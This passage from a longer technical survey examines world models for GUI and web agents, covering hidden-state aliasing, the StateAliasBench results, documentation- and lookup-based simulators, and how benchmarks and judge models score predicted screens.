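A description of the change helps the editor a great deal, even if it comes from an untrained model. Better descriptions alone bring no clear further gain, and the rest of the improvement comes from training the editor. Even then, the text score is 0.716, a serious limitation for spreadsheets, which are mostly text and numbers. Another risk is that if the first model predicts the wrong dialog, the editor will draw it convincingly.

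### Predicting features and drawing nothing

Yu and colleagues question whether a model that only helps choose actions needs to produce a screen. If pressing "Send" leads to a login page, the model only needs to predict that the agent will have to log in. They also find that both Code2World and a diffusion model tend to predict screens too similar to the current one, especially when the real change is large. Generating code reduces the copying that Koh and colleagues found in image generators but doesn't eliminate it.

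Their Latent World Action Model builds on Qwen3-VL-8B. It receives the screenshot, the goal, the earlier actions and a list of candidate actions from an agent, and condenses all of this into one internal vector. Two small additional networks read the vector. One scores the candidates, and the other predicts a vector ẑ that should match the vector z⁺ of the true next screenshot. The loss for the second is

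L = −log [ exp(ẑ·z⁺/τ) / (exp(ẑ·z⁺/τ) + Σₙ exp(ẑ·n/τ)) ],

where each n is the vector of a wrong answer. The wrong answers are the current screen and a store of screens from other transitions. All vectors have length 1, so ẑ·z⁺ is their cosine similarity, and τ is 0.07.

Including the current screen among the wrong answers discourages copying. If the mug pages before and after the click have a similarity of 0.9, and we ignore the other wrong answers, a perfect prediction has a loss of about 0.21 and a copy of the current page has a loss of about 1.64. If the loss were one minus the similarity to the true screen, the copy's loss would be only 0.1 higher than the perfect prediction's.

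After training, Yu and colleagues discard the network that predicts the next screen and keep the one that scores candidates. A decision with Qwen3-VL-8B then takes 4.83 seconds, barely more than without a world model.

This stretches the term "world model". The model is trained to identify the recorded action among the candidates, but the training data contain the next screen only for that action, so the model never learns what the others would have led to. In use, it outputs a preference among candidates rather than a predicted screen, so an agent cannot practise on its output and no one can check it against the real screen.

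Scoring also contributed more to the results than prediction did. On AndroidWorld, the agent alone completed 27.68 percent of tasks. Training the model to score candidates, without predicting the next screen, raised this to 36.36 percent. Adding prediction raised it to 38.18 percent with a plain similarity loss and 40.18 percent with the loss above. With just over a hundred tasks, the standard error of each rate is about 4.5 points, so the last two increases could be due to chance. The same agent reached 28.57 percent with Code2World and 33.93 percent with the diffusion model, but neither model had been trained to pick the recorded action from a list.

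## Does the visible interface determine what comes next?

A better output format can't help when the input leaves out the fact that determines the outcome. Suppose an agent opens the blue mug's page from search results that list the mug as in stock in one session and sold out in another. The product page doesn't repeat this information, so it looks the same in both sessions. Clicking "Add to cart" raises the counter to 3 in the first session and brings up an out-of-stock message in the second.

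This is state aliasing. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) defines it in terms of histories, where a history h is everything the interface has shown and the agent has done so far. Let O(h) be the current observation and P(· | h, a) the probabilities of the possible next observations after action a. Two histories h and h′ are aliased if

O(h) = O(h′), but P(· | h, a) ≠ P(· | h′, a) for at least one action a.

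The two mug sessions are aliased because of the "Add to cart" button. Clicking "Home" has the same result in both, so a model can predict that result from the page alone.

The idea comes from reinforcement learning. In the early 1990s, Whitehead and Ballard, and separately Chrisman, studied "perceptual aliasing", where different states produce the same immediate observation. In 2001, Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed predictive state representations, which describe a state by predictions of what will be observed after different actions. Under this approach, a model of the shop doesn't need to represent how many mugs are in the warehouse if it can predict whether the click will succeed.

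Many interface world models, including gWorld by Koh and colleagues, still predict from the current observation and the action alone.

### What the missing fact costs

Suppose the two mug sessions are equally common and each outcome is certain once the history is known. A model that receives only the page has to make the same prediction for both. If it gives probability q to "3 items" and 1 − q to the out-of-stock message, its average loss is

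L(q) = −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q).

This loss is lowest at q = ½, where it equals exactly one bit, or ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A perfect model that received the history would have zero loss, so the entire 0.69 nats comes from not knowing which session this is.

In general, the best shared prediction is the average of the two true distributions, weighted by how common each history is. The extra loss is then a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is above zero whenever the two distributions differ. If only one mug page in twenty is out of stock, the cost falls to

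−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20 nats.

These amounts are easy to overlook in a total loss that consists mostly of copied tokens.

Many world models output one page instead of a set of probabilities. Such a model predicts either the higher counter or the message, so it can never be right about both sessions. Ordinary accuracy may hide this. If one page in twenty is out of stock, a model that always predicts "3 items" is right 95 percent of the time, although it cannot distinguish the two cases. A test for aliasing must therefore present both histories and count a success only if the model predicts both outcomes correctly.

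### Missing information and model error

Giving the model more input can fail for two reasons, because the input may still lack the deciding fact or because the model may not use it. *The GUI Is Not the State* separates the two. Let H be the history, O the current observation, A the action and O′ the next observation. Let U be any extra input computed from the history and the action, such as a note that the mug is sold out. If L(U) is the model's average loss with this input, and L\* is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach with the whole history, then

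L(U) − L\* = I(H; O′ | O, U, A) + E[KL(p ‖ q)].

The first term is the missing information, meaning how much the full history would add to a prediction from O, U and A. The second is the model error, which measures how far the model's probabilities q are from the correct probabilities p, given the model's input.

A model's average log loss equals the uncertainty (entropy) that remains given its input, plus the model error. Subtracting L\*, the uncertainty that remains given the whole history, leaves the model error plus the missing information, which is the difference between the two uncertainties.

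With only the mug page, the missing information is ln 2. Adding the note "sold out" reduces it to zero, and so does adding the whole history, which includes the search results. But the model error may be larger with the whole history, because the model has to find one relevant line among many pages.

Some uncertainty is part of L\* and appears in neither term. For example, if no page has ever shown the stock level, the history doesn't reveal it either.

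### Pairs of identical screens

In September 2026, *The GUI Is Not the State* introduced StateAliasBench, a set of 800 matched pairs from real Android apps. In each pair, a program carries out two different histories that end on the same screen, then performs the same action in both. There are 200 pairs for each of four kinds of hidden state, based on 25 templates. These are typical examples:

| Hidden state | Difference between the histories | Shared screen | Shared action | Outcomes |
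|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored files | One confirms moving a file, the other cancels | Empty file search | Type the file's name | The file appears, or there are no matches |
| Clipboard | Each copies a different text | Blank note | Paste | Different texts |
| Ordered lists | Same songs queued in a different order | "Now Playing" | Open the queue | Different orders |
| Timers | Timers started at different times | Date and time settings | Wait, then open the notifications | The timer has gone off, or it has not |

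The researchers found that the complete request each world model receives, including the prompt and the processed screenshot, was identical within all 800 pairs. To rule out chance as the cause of the different outcomes, they replayed one pair from every template three times, and all 150 runs ended as expected. For scoring, a browser renders the predicted screen and a program extracts the visible text, so the results don't depend on a judge model.

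They tested Code2World and gWorld in their 8-billion-parameter versions, without changing the models' weights. A pair counts only if both predicted screens are right:

| World model and input | Files (%) | Clipboard (%) | Lists (%) | Timers (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Code2World, current screen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code2World, raw history | 2.0 | 51.0 | 0 | 0 | 13.25 |
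| Code2World, recovered state | 80.0 | 85.0 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 79.38 |
| Code2World, true state | 85.0 | 100 | 84.0 | 95.0 | 91.00 |
| gWorld, current screen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gWorld, raw history | 14.0 | 46.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 15.38 |
| gWorld, recovered state | 84.0 | 84.0 | 68.0 | 86.5 | 80.63 |
| gWorld, true state | 93.0 | 98.0 | 84.5 | 100 | 93.88 |

Both models score zero when given only the current screen because of how the benchmark is designed. They generate text without randomness, so they give identical answers to identical requests and fail every pair. The zeros confirm that the pairs match, but they don't measure how often aliasing occurs in ordinary use, because the benchmark contains only aliased cases.

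When the models received the raw history of every earlier screen and action, they got about half of the clipboard pairs right and very few of the others, although the history usually contained the answer. A model can copy clipboard text from an earlier screen, but it has to keep track of several insertions for a queue and subtract for a timer. For Code2World, adding the history lowered the share of correct individual file predictions from 29 to 12 percent.

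Both models were trained to predict from single screens, so a prompt containing a series of screens differed from their training data. WebWorld, which was trained on histories, was not part of the test. The result therefore shows only that adding history helps little when a model wasn't trained to use it.

### Recovering the state from the history

The "recovered state" in the table comes from a separate, much smaller model based on Qwen3.5-2B. It reads the history and writes a short structured record, such as that a timer is active with 300 seconds left, or that a file exists at its destination but no longer at its source. The model was trained on only 2,538 examples, with labels taken from the device through read-only access to the apps' data.

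The researchers trained one specialist model for each of the four kinds of hidden state, then trained a single model both to imitate the specialists and to reproduce the correct records. On average, the specialists recovered both states of a pair 87.88 percent of the time, the combined model 84.88 percent, and a model trained on the same examples without specialists 83.63 percent. The specialists helped most on the clipboard, where training without them reached only 69.5 percent.

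On single histories, the combined model recovered 88.6 percent of states exactly. When the researchers changed the apps in which the actions took place or in which the history ended, exact recovery dropped to 79.75 percent, with timers lowest at 72 percent. The drop was smaller for histories with up to 32 relevant or distracting actions, where the model recovered 85.25 percent.

The estimator also receives an instruction specifying the kind of state to look for. For the mug, the instruction would be to track stock levels. To write one for a new website, someone would first have to know which hidden facts matter.

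### Who does the predicting?

A recovered state doesn't go straight to the world model. A set of fixed rules first works out what the action will do. If a timer has r seconds left and the action is to wait for Δ seconds, the rule is:

- no active timer: no timer notification;
- Δ ≥ r: the timer has gone off;
- Δ < r: the timer is still running, with r − Δ seconds left.

The prompt then describes the resulting screen in detail. When a timer has 300 seconds left and the wait is 360 seconds, Code2World receives an instruction to draw a notification card with exactly three lines: "Clock", "Time's up" and "Stop". The prompt therefore already contains the answer to the benchmark's question, and the world model only has to draw it.

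An appendix to *The GUI Is Not the State* tests how much the rules contribute, for files and timers only. The recovered states come from the specialists and stay the same throughout, while the prompt gives the world model more and more help:

| Information in the prompt | Files, Code2World (%) | Files, gWorld (%) | Timers, Code2World (%) | Timers, gWorld (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recovered state only | 1.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
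| Plus the action's consequence | 4.0 | 14.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus a description of the screen's layout | 26.0 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 22.5 |
| Full prompt, rewritten for each world model | 78.5 | 85.5 | 84.0 | 88.5 |

Given only the recovered state, the world models got at most one pair in eight right. The specialists had recovered both states in more than 85 percent of these pairs, so almost all of the failure was model error rather than missing information. More surprisingly, the scores hardly change in the second row, where the prompt also states the outcome in words. Evidently the models were poor at following additional instructions as well as at working out consequences.

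The full prompt changes several things at once, including where the outcome appears and what other text surrounds it, so the last increase can't be attributed to any single change. The predictions improved in more than layout. Of the 319 timer predictions by Code2World that became correct at this step, 311 had previously shown the wrong timer outcome.

In the complete system, the estimator tracks the state, hand-written rules predict the result, and the world model draws it. When the estimator recovered both states correctly, Code2World drew both screens correctly in about 92 percent of pairs. The predicted screens also became more similar to the real ones, with DINOv2 similarity rising from 0.47 to 0.62 for Code2World. This is expected because the prompt describes the screen to draw.

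The average scores of about 80 percent are good evidence that a small model can recover hidden state from a history, but weak evidence that a world model can predict from that state. A world model trained with such records in its input might learn to do so, but neither of these two was trained this way. The rules also limit where the method applies. A timer's rules are simple, but a shop's rules for discounts, deliveries and reserved stock are on its server, where outsiders cannot read them.

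### Two or three tasks

The researchers also gave the recovered state to Code2World while it helped agents choose actions on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. The agents themselves did not receive it. In numbers of tasks completed, the results are:

| Agent | Alone | With Code2World | With Code2World and recovered state |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 68 | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48 | 52 | 55 |

The last step adds 1.72 and 2.58 percentage points, or two and three tasks. *The GUI Is Not the State* also reports these as "relative gains" of 66.4 and 74.8 percent, which compare the two extra tasks with the three that Code2World had already added, and the three extra tasks with the four it had already added. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

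The results for Qwen3-VL-8B are somewhat more encouraging. The recovered state added three successes and no failures, and all three tasks involve deleting, moving or copying files, one of the four kinds of state that the estimator tracks. In the deletion task, the ordinary prediction showed a file with a similar name, and the agent kept scrolling until it ran out of steps. With the recovered state, it used the search function and found the right file. But the difference could be chance, because if a coin flip decided which version solved each of the three tasks, the same version would solve all three a quarter of the time.

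### Keeping more history, or reading the manual

The simplest alternative is to train the world model on longer histories, as WebWorld and WebEvolver do. This needs no hand-written rules or list of relevant facts, but a history contains only what the interface has shown. StateAliasBench tests a single step after the history, while *GUI-CC* examines how history affects longer rollouts.

Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, instead give the world model documentation, such as online tutorials for the software. Their system works as follows:

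1. A language model rewrites the task as a search query. The system retrieves the most similar passages from a collection of tutorials, and a language model ranks them by relevance.
2. The policy proposes one or more candidate actions, depending on how uncertain it is.
3. For each candidate, the world model reads the tutorials and imagines several steps ahead in a single stretch of written reasoning.
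4. The world model ranks the imagined sequences against each other, and the agent carries out the first action of the best one.

Mei and colleagues first tested whether language models need this help. When three models had to pick the true next page from two similar ones, they were right 77 to 86 percent of the time. When they had to write a full plan for a task, only 50 to 65 percent of the plans agreed with the documented procedure, and retrieval raised this to between 85 and 95 percent. However, the documented procedure the judge used came from tutorials, so a model could do well by repeating what it had just read.

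The tests with agents are better evidence. They cover 87 OSWorld tasks and 113 WebArena tasks for which tutorials exist, with three runs each. The column "Tutorials only" is for an agent that reads the tutorials but has no world model:

| Model and benchmark | Agent alone (%) | Tutorials only (%) | WebDreamer (%) | R-WoM (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld | 26.4 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 37.5 |
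| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OSWorld | 22.4 | 22.2 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OSWorld | 28.5 | 27.8 | 31.2 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, WebArena | 21.8 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, WebArena | 27.7 | 30.7 | 29.8 | 33.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, WebArena | 28.9 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 34.6 |

R-WoM scores highest in all six rows, beating the runner-up by 1.8 to 7.3 points. It differs from WebDreamer in more than its use of tutorials, since WebDreamer scores each candidate separately and alternates between two models to imagine further steps. But results improved again when Mei and colleagues replaced the retrieved tutorials with hand-picked ones, so the tutorials seem to matter. They also helped with longer imagined sequences. Success peaked at about three steps with R-WoM, while WebDreamer got no better after two.

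For tasks without tutorials, a language model wrote about 1,300 tutorials from 2,000 recorded desktop sessions. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a newer model, the agent completed 45.8 percent of these tasks alone, 46.4 percent with WebDreamer and 49.3 percent with R-WoM.

A manual describes how the software works in general. It may cover the message shown for sold-out items, but not whether this mug is sold out. The two mug sessions have the same goal and the same page, so retrieval would return the same tutorials for both. Documentation can therefore reduce model error but can't resolve an aliased pair by itself. R-WoM has an indirect way around this, because its world model also receives the policy's reasoning, which may include information from an earlier page.

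### Looking it up before predicting

A world model could also look up facts it needs, such as whether an item is in stock. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that can read from the real environment, but not change it, before predicting an action's result. It can open a file, list records or make an approved query, up to six times per predicted step, and can use each result to choose the next lookup. It can also run short Python programs, for example to replace a phrase in a long document without retyping the rest.

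For the mug, the simulator would look up the stock record, find a zero and predict the out-of-stock message. Such records can contain facts that no page has displayed, so the simulator can predict more accurately than is possible from history alone.

However, lookups show the environment's current state, which doesn't reflect actions the agent has only imagined. If the real cart contains two items and the agent imagines clicking "Add to cart", a lookup will still show two items, so the simulator has to keep track of the third.

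When each lookup depends on the previous result, choosing lookups one at a time can require far fewer than choosing them all in advance. Suppose a cart record points to one of ten discount codes, the code to one of ten sets of terms, and the terms to one of ten exceptions, which determines the price. A system that chooses each lookup after seeing the last result needs four, while one that has to choose them all in advance faces 1,000 possible end points. Li and colleagues prove that with D stages and K options at each, D + 1 lookups are enough when chosen one at a time, while a fixed selection needs on the order of K^D. This is a worst case, and there is no such advantage if the relevant record is obvious from the start.

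They tested the system on τ-bench (customer service with database tools), AppWorld (everyday apps controlled through code) and OfficeBench (documents, spreadsheets and email). For each task, the agent worked through 16 complete attempts in simulation, the simulator picked the most promising one, and the agent carried out only that one for real. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as both agent and simulator, the success rates across all tasks in each benchmark were:

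| Source of the simulated responses | τ-bench (%) | AppWorld (%) | OfficeBench (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language model with a fixed summary of the environment | 25.6 | 14.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, trained as a world model | 62.8 | 28.5 | 54.0 |
| Simulator with lookups | 78.7 | 45.3 | 61.7 |
| The real environment | 81.1 | 81.4 | 69.3 |

Lookups beat the trained world model on all three. They come fairly close to the real environment on two of them, but a large gap remains on AppWorld. Making four predictions for each step and combining them raises the AppWorld result to 69.4 percent, which means that much of the remaining error varies from one prediction to the next.

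The simulator's individual predictions were right 41.1 percent of the time on AppWorld and 82.2 percent on OfficeBench, compared with about 6 to 7 percent for the language model with a fixed summary. These tests did not include Qwen-AgentWorld.

A further experiment compares lookups chosen one at a time with the same number chosen in advance. Choosing in advance lowered GPT-5.4's success rate from 53.9 to 38.0 percent on the hardest AppWorld tasks, but only from 87.6 to 82.2 percent on the easiest. This agrees with the proof, since harder tasks tend to have longer trails. However, on seven of the eight groups of tasks, the number of tasks solved fell by exactly the same amount for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, such as by 41 out of 258 in the hardest AppWorld group. Two models with such different success rates are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so the size of the effect is doubtful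 until someone repeats the experiment.

None of these benchmarks involves screenshots or accessibility trees, and all of them provide a way to read data without changing it. A company that runs an agent on its own systems could provide similar read-only access, but an agent shopping on someone else's website can't read the stock records. It could open other pages to gather information, but this can also change data. For example, opening a message may mark it as read.

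## How is a predicted state scored?

In the simplest test, a model has to recognise the correct next page instead of writing it. Chae and colleagues tested four general-purpose models this way in 2024, before training their own. They recorded people carrying out 100 WebArena instructions, then gave each model a page, the correct action and two candidate next pages. One candidate was the page that followed, and the other was a similarly worded page that a text-comparison program picked from the same recording. The models chose correctly 54.75 percent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50 percent, and people did far better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better than chance.

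A score like this depends on how hard the wrong page is to rule out. After a click on "Add to cart", the wrong candidate might be the same mug page with the counter still at 2, and the model would have to notice a single digit. The choice would be easier if the wrong candidate were the cart page. The 2024 figure is also out of date for general-purpose models. In 2025, three models given a similar choice by Mei and colleagues were right 77 to 86 percent of the time.

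An agent has no candidate pages to choose from before it acts, so most later tests score the prediction the model writes. The newest general-purpose language models with results on the tests below are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. No results have turned up for models released since September 2026, so these scores may understate what current models can do.

### Overlap and resemblance

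The measures that take the least work use a program to compare the prediction with what happened. ROUGE counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore compares vectors that a language model assigns to the words. Suppose the true description is "The cart counter goes from 2 to 3". A prediction that ends in "4" instead shares seven of the eight words, so it scores well even though it is wrong. The prediction "There are now three items in the basket" is correct but shares only the word "the".

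Tree similarity compares the elements of two pages. The score can be too high when a model copies the old page, or too low when two HTML pages look the same but nest their elements differently. Xiao and colleagues report that such measures give uniformly low scores on HTML, and that overlap measures fail to separate good models from bad ones when the change is complex.

SigLIP and DINOv2 similarity play the same role for screenshots. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the image generator Janus-Pro-7B slightly beat GPT-5, which wrote code, on SigLIP similarity (79.85 to 78.07). But when a judge decided whether the screen followed from the action, Janus-Pro-7B scored 58.10 and GPT-5 94.02. Similarity rewards copies of the current screen, and it also penalises code that draws a labelled box in place of a photo.

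Image similarity is more useful for comparing two predictions made from the same screen. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, studied steps where an evaluator had read Code2World's predictions and overruled a phone agent's first choice of action. They kept the cases where this either found the action in the human recording or lost it. They then measured how much closer the predicted screen for the new action was to the true next screen than the predicted screen for the old one. The table gives the probability that a helpful change scores higher than a harmful one, so 0.5 is chance:

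| Similarity measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as evaluator | Claude Opus 4.8 as evaluator |
|---|---:|---:|
| SigLIP | 0.725 | 0.746 |
| Page elements | 0.711 | 0.671 |
| Text vectors | 0.517 | 0.495 |

Scoring only the new action's screen, without comparing it with the old one's, lowered SigLIP's result to about 0.6. A plausible reason is that the comparison cancels out whatever the two predictions share, such as the background. The result for text vectors suggests that they miss the small differences that matter. An agent can't use any of these scores while it works, because they require the true next screen.

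### Grading the effect of an action

A judge model can ignore differences in wording and check whether the action had the right effect. Xiao and colleagues built WebWorld-Bench this way, with GPT-4o as the judge. For its Factuality Score, the judge receives the history, the action, the prediction and the true next page. It gives 1 if the main effect is clearly present, 0.7 if it is mostly present, 0.4 if the action affected the right kind of element but in largely the wrong way, and 0 if the effect is missing. The judge is instructed to ignore minor differences, so a prediction with the right cart counter but the wrong price could score 1.

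The benchmark has nine dimensions. Four test whether the model handles long histories, large page changes, small changes such as an opened menu, and several browser tabs. Another four test the page formats XML, HTML, Markdown and Playwright, and the last requires a description in words. The format dimensions therefore make up almost half of the average, and a model that struggles with unfamiliar notation loses points repeatedly for the same weakness.

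WebWorld-32B averages 71.0 percent, effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.1 at 71.3 and Gemini 3 Pro at 70.3. The test pages were new to WebWorld, but they came from the same pipeline as its training data, which gave it an advantage.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the very low scores of some open models to output format rather than a lack of ability. This is convincing for WebSynthesis-8B, which they trained on another group's recordings of accessibility trees. It scores 73.2 percent on pages with several tabs but only 0.4 percent on HTML. Their detailed explanation covers three of these models, all with specialised training, but not Qwen3-8B, which they only prompted and which averages 26.9 percent.

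### Real or generated?

WebWorld-Bench also has a Web Turing Score. The judge receives the predicted page and the real page, without labels, and picks the more believable one. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge picks the prediction, so 50 percent would mean that the judge can't tell them apart. Claude Opus 4.1 has the highest average, at 47.4 percent.

A believable prediction can still be wrong. On the part of the test that asks for written descriptions, Claude Opus 4.1 has the highest Turing score of the four commercial models (63.0 percent) and the lowest factuality (29.4 percent). The judge preferred its descriptions to the real ones in most comparisons, though they usually missed what the action did. The problem is worse when the outcome is rare, as when the mug is sold out and the usual confirmation may look more believable than the out-of-stock message that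 really appeared.

### Two judges, nearly the same ranking

Xiao and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge (all figures in percent):

| Model | Factuality, GPT-4o judging | Factuality, Claude judging | Turing, GPT-4o judging | Turing, Claude judging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3 | 72.8 | 43.2 | 36.5 |
| WebWorld-8B | 70.1 | 67.6 | 42.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7 | 59.9 | 36.2 | 31.9 |
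| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 51.6 | 35.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.1 | 37.0 | 23.0 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.0 | 35.3 | 22.7 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 | 27.3 | 17.4 | 11.7 |

Both judges rank the models identically on factuality, and only one pair of models swaps places on the Turing score. GPT-4o's own factuality score falls by 7.9 points when Claude is the judge, while no other model's changes by more than 3.1. Its Turing score falls by 14.4 points, compared with 4.3 to 10.5 for the others. GPT-4o probably favours its own predictions, but not by enough to change its rank on either measure.

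Agreement between judges also has a limit as evidence. Both follow the same instructions, so both may overlook a wrong price.

### GPT-4o against Qwen3-8B

GPT-4o scores 59.5 percent for factuality on WebWorld-Bench, and Qwen3-8B scores 26.9 percent. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* reports the opposite order on predicted-state matching, where a judge uses the prediction to pick out the true next page. Qwen3-8B scores 62.86 percent on that test, and GPT-4o scores 49.40 percent, no better than guessing. Neither model had special training for either test.

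The 13.5-point gap between the two models in the matching result is too large to be due to chance. The published percentages for the five sites are consistent with a test set of 875 pairs, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points for the difference. The pairs are not fully independent, since about four come from each starting page, but even if the standard error were twice as large, the gap would be nearly three times it.

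GPT-4o's bias toward its own output can't explain the WebWorld-Bench result either, because Claude Opus 4.1 also rates GPT-4o much higher, at 51.6 percent to 27.3 percent.

The matching test may have a similar bias, because its judge, Qwen3-32B, is a larger relative of Qwen3-8B and may interpret descriptions by a Qwen model more easily. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* repeated the test with GPT-4o and Llama as judges, but only for three models trained as world models. Their scores changed by up to 5.8 points, less than half the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B. A bias of that size would not explain the whole gap, but nobody has tested these two models with another judge.

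The required format can explain most of GPT-4o's lead on WebWorld-Bench. Eight of the nine dimensions require a whole page in some notation, while the matching test accepts any description. In the one dimension that requires a description in words, GPT-4o leads by only 34.2 percent to 28.8 percent. Because GPT-4o still leads there, the format can't explain why it falls behind on the matching test.

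The judge on WebWorld-Bench sees the action, so it can work out what a vague prediction refers to, while the judge on the matching test sees only the prediction and the two candidate pages. A prediction such as "the requested section opens" might therefore earn credit on WebWorld-Bench but be useless on the matching test.

GPT-4o's matching score is suspiciously low. A model can often succeed on this test by restating the action, yet GPT-4o scores near chance, between 44 and 56 percent, on all five sites, and GPT-4o-mini is also at chance. Their answers may not have reached the judge in usable form, for example because the models left out the required tags or wrote long trees that broke off early. The paper prints no predictions by either model, so readers can't check this.

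The papers therefore rule out chance as an explanation on the matching test and self-preference as one on WebWorld-Bench. The explanation could still be a bias in the Qwen judge, vague descriptions or a technical fault. Researchers could test these by having both models describe the same transitions in words, then scoring the descriptions with both methods and with judges from several model families. Until then, GPT-4o's 49.40 percent is weak evidence that it predicts web pages badly.

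### Four questions about a phone screen

Zheng and colleagues' four judge-based measures for Code2World differ in what the judge receives, and this affects how they behave on unfamiliar material. One of the two test sets comes from the same kind of device as the training data, and the other from different devices and tasks that span several apps:

| Measure | What the judge receives | Same device | Other devices |
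|---|---|---:|---:|
| Action adherence | Current screen, action, predicted screen | 94.28 | 92.73 |
| Action identifiability | Current and predicted screens | 88.64 | 78.22 |
| Element alignment | True and predicted next screens | 71.35 | 55.46 |
| Layout integrity | True and predicted next screens | 70.32 | 49.78 |

Action adherence hardly falls on the other devices, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model has learned how interfaces respond in general. But the judge that scores action adherence isn't given the true next screen, so it can't detect a prediction that is plausible but wrong. The two measures that use the true screen fall by 16 and 21 points. Some of that drop must come from layouts that no model could predict, and the rest may be real errors that action adherence doesn't detect.

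Action identifiability only requires the judge to name the type of action. If the agent clicks "Add to cart" and the model predicts the cart page, the judge can answer "click" and the prediction passes, even though a different click leads to that page. A model that copies the current screen fails, because a copy shows no change from which to infer the action.

Qwen3-VL-8B is the judge for all four. It also provided the rewards during training and is the model Code2World started from, so Code2World may have learned what this judge accepts. Its score of 94.28 for action adherence on the first test set is therefore weak evidence that it predicts as well as GPT-5, which scored 94.02 without such training.

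### Grades and yes-or-no questions

*MobileWorldBench* scores predictions about phone screens in two ways. On 250 recorded steps, the model describes what will change, and GPT-4o is given the true next screen and grades the description from 0 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. On another 500 steps, the model answers yes-or-no questions about the next screen. GPT-4o wrote 4,000 candidate questions, and automatic filters and human checks reduced these to 1,787.

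| Model | Description (out of 15) | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 12.16 | 65.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.11 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.00 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.98 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.84 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on phone transitions | 12.39 | 71.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answers the most questions correctly but ranks low on descriptions. *MobileWorldBench* attributes the low rank to long answers with invented details, which reduce its accuracy. But all the untrained models score between 11.81 and 12.16 on descriptions, so their order means little.

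GPT-4o gave Qwen3-VL-235B 13.08 out of 15 when the model received the true next screen and only had to describe the change, and 12.16 when it did not receive that screen. The difference is less than one point, so the grades can hardly separate a good prediction from a mediocre one. The accuracy grade agrees with people to some extent. In 83 percent of 3,000 comparisons, it predicted which description human judges would pick as more helpful for choosing an action.

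The questions separate models better. People answered 84.4 percent correctly from the current screen and the action, and 100 percent when they also saw the next screen. The 100 percent results from filtering out every question where the human answer differed from GPT-4o's. The 84.4 percent is more informative because it suggests that even people familiar with phones can't foresee some of what will appear.

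A change of judge can affect a score more than a change of model. When Xu and colleagues ran the description test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B's score dropped from 11.84 to 9.25. Among newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10.65 and GPT-5.2 scored 10.48. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's listed score of 12.11 is probably not comparable, because all four figures in its row are identical to those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *MobileWorldBench*. If they were copied from there, GPT-4o was the judge. On descriptions of the whole screen, where the figures are not duplicated, Claude 4.6 Sonnet scores below both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

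### When several next screens are possible

*MobileWorldBench* gives the example of scrolling to the top of a news app. New articles will probably appear, but a model can't predict their headlines. A measure that compares the prediction with the one recorded screen penalises every other plausible set of articles. A judge that ignores such details avoids this problem, but it may also ignore a detail that the task depends on.

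Scoring against a single recording also rewards overconfidence. When the mug is sold out behind one in twenty identical pages, always predicting the confirmation is right 95 percent of the time. A model that knows the odds and varies its predictions to match them is right only

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent

of the time. The log loss used in training favours the second model, since raising the probability of the confirmation from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the average loss from 0.20 to 0.24 nats. But a judge that reads one written prediction has no probabilities to work with. WebWorld's tendency to predict outcomes that favour the agent would therefore cost it little on WebWorld-Bench, as long as most recorded actions succeed.

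*MobileWorldBench* gets around part of the problem by asking only about relevant facts. *The GUI Is Not the State* tests both outcomes where identical screens lead to different results. Tang and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't score the screen at all. They train two evaluators to choose between actions, identical except that one also receives the predicted screens. The "decision value" of the world model is

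DV = M(with predictions) − M(without predictions),

where M is any measure of how well the evaluator chooses. Unpredictable headlines then cost nothing unless they affect the choice. The result depends on the evaluator, however, because the same predictions may help a weak one and add nothing to a strong one.

### True inputs and predicted inputs

All of these tests give the model a real current page and score one prediction, even the "Long-Horizon Consistency" part of WebWorld-Bench. That part uses recordings of more than ten steps, but the history in the prompt consists of real pages, so errors in the model's own predictions can't accumulate.

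A one-step score is the right test for single-step lookahead, since the agent also starts from a real page. In a rollout, however, a predicted page that has lost its "Cart" link becomes the next input, and a one-step score doesn't measure how the model handles such a page. Judges can also miss the omission, because a missing link is a minor difference when the click's main effect was to raise the counter. *GUI-CC* therefore feeds each prediction back in as the next input.

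## What errors do these models make over one step and many?

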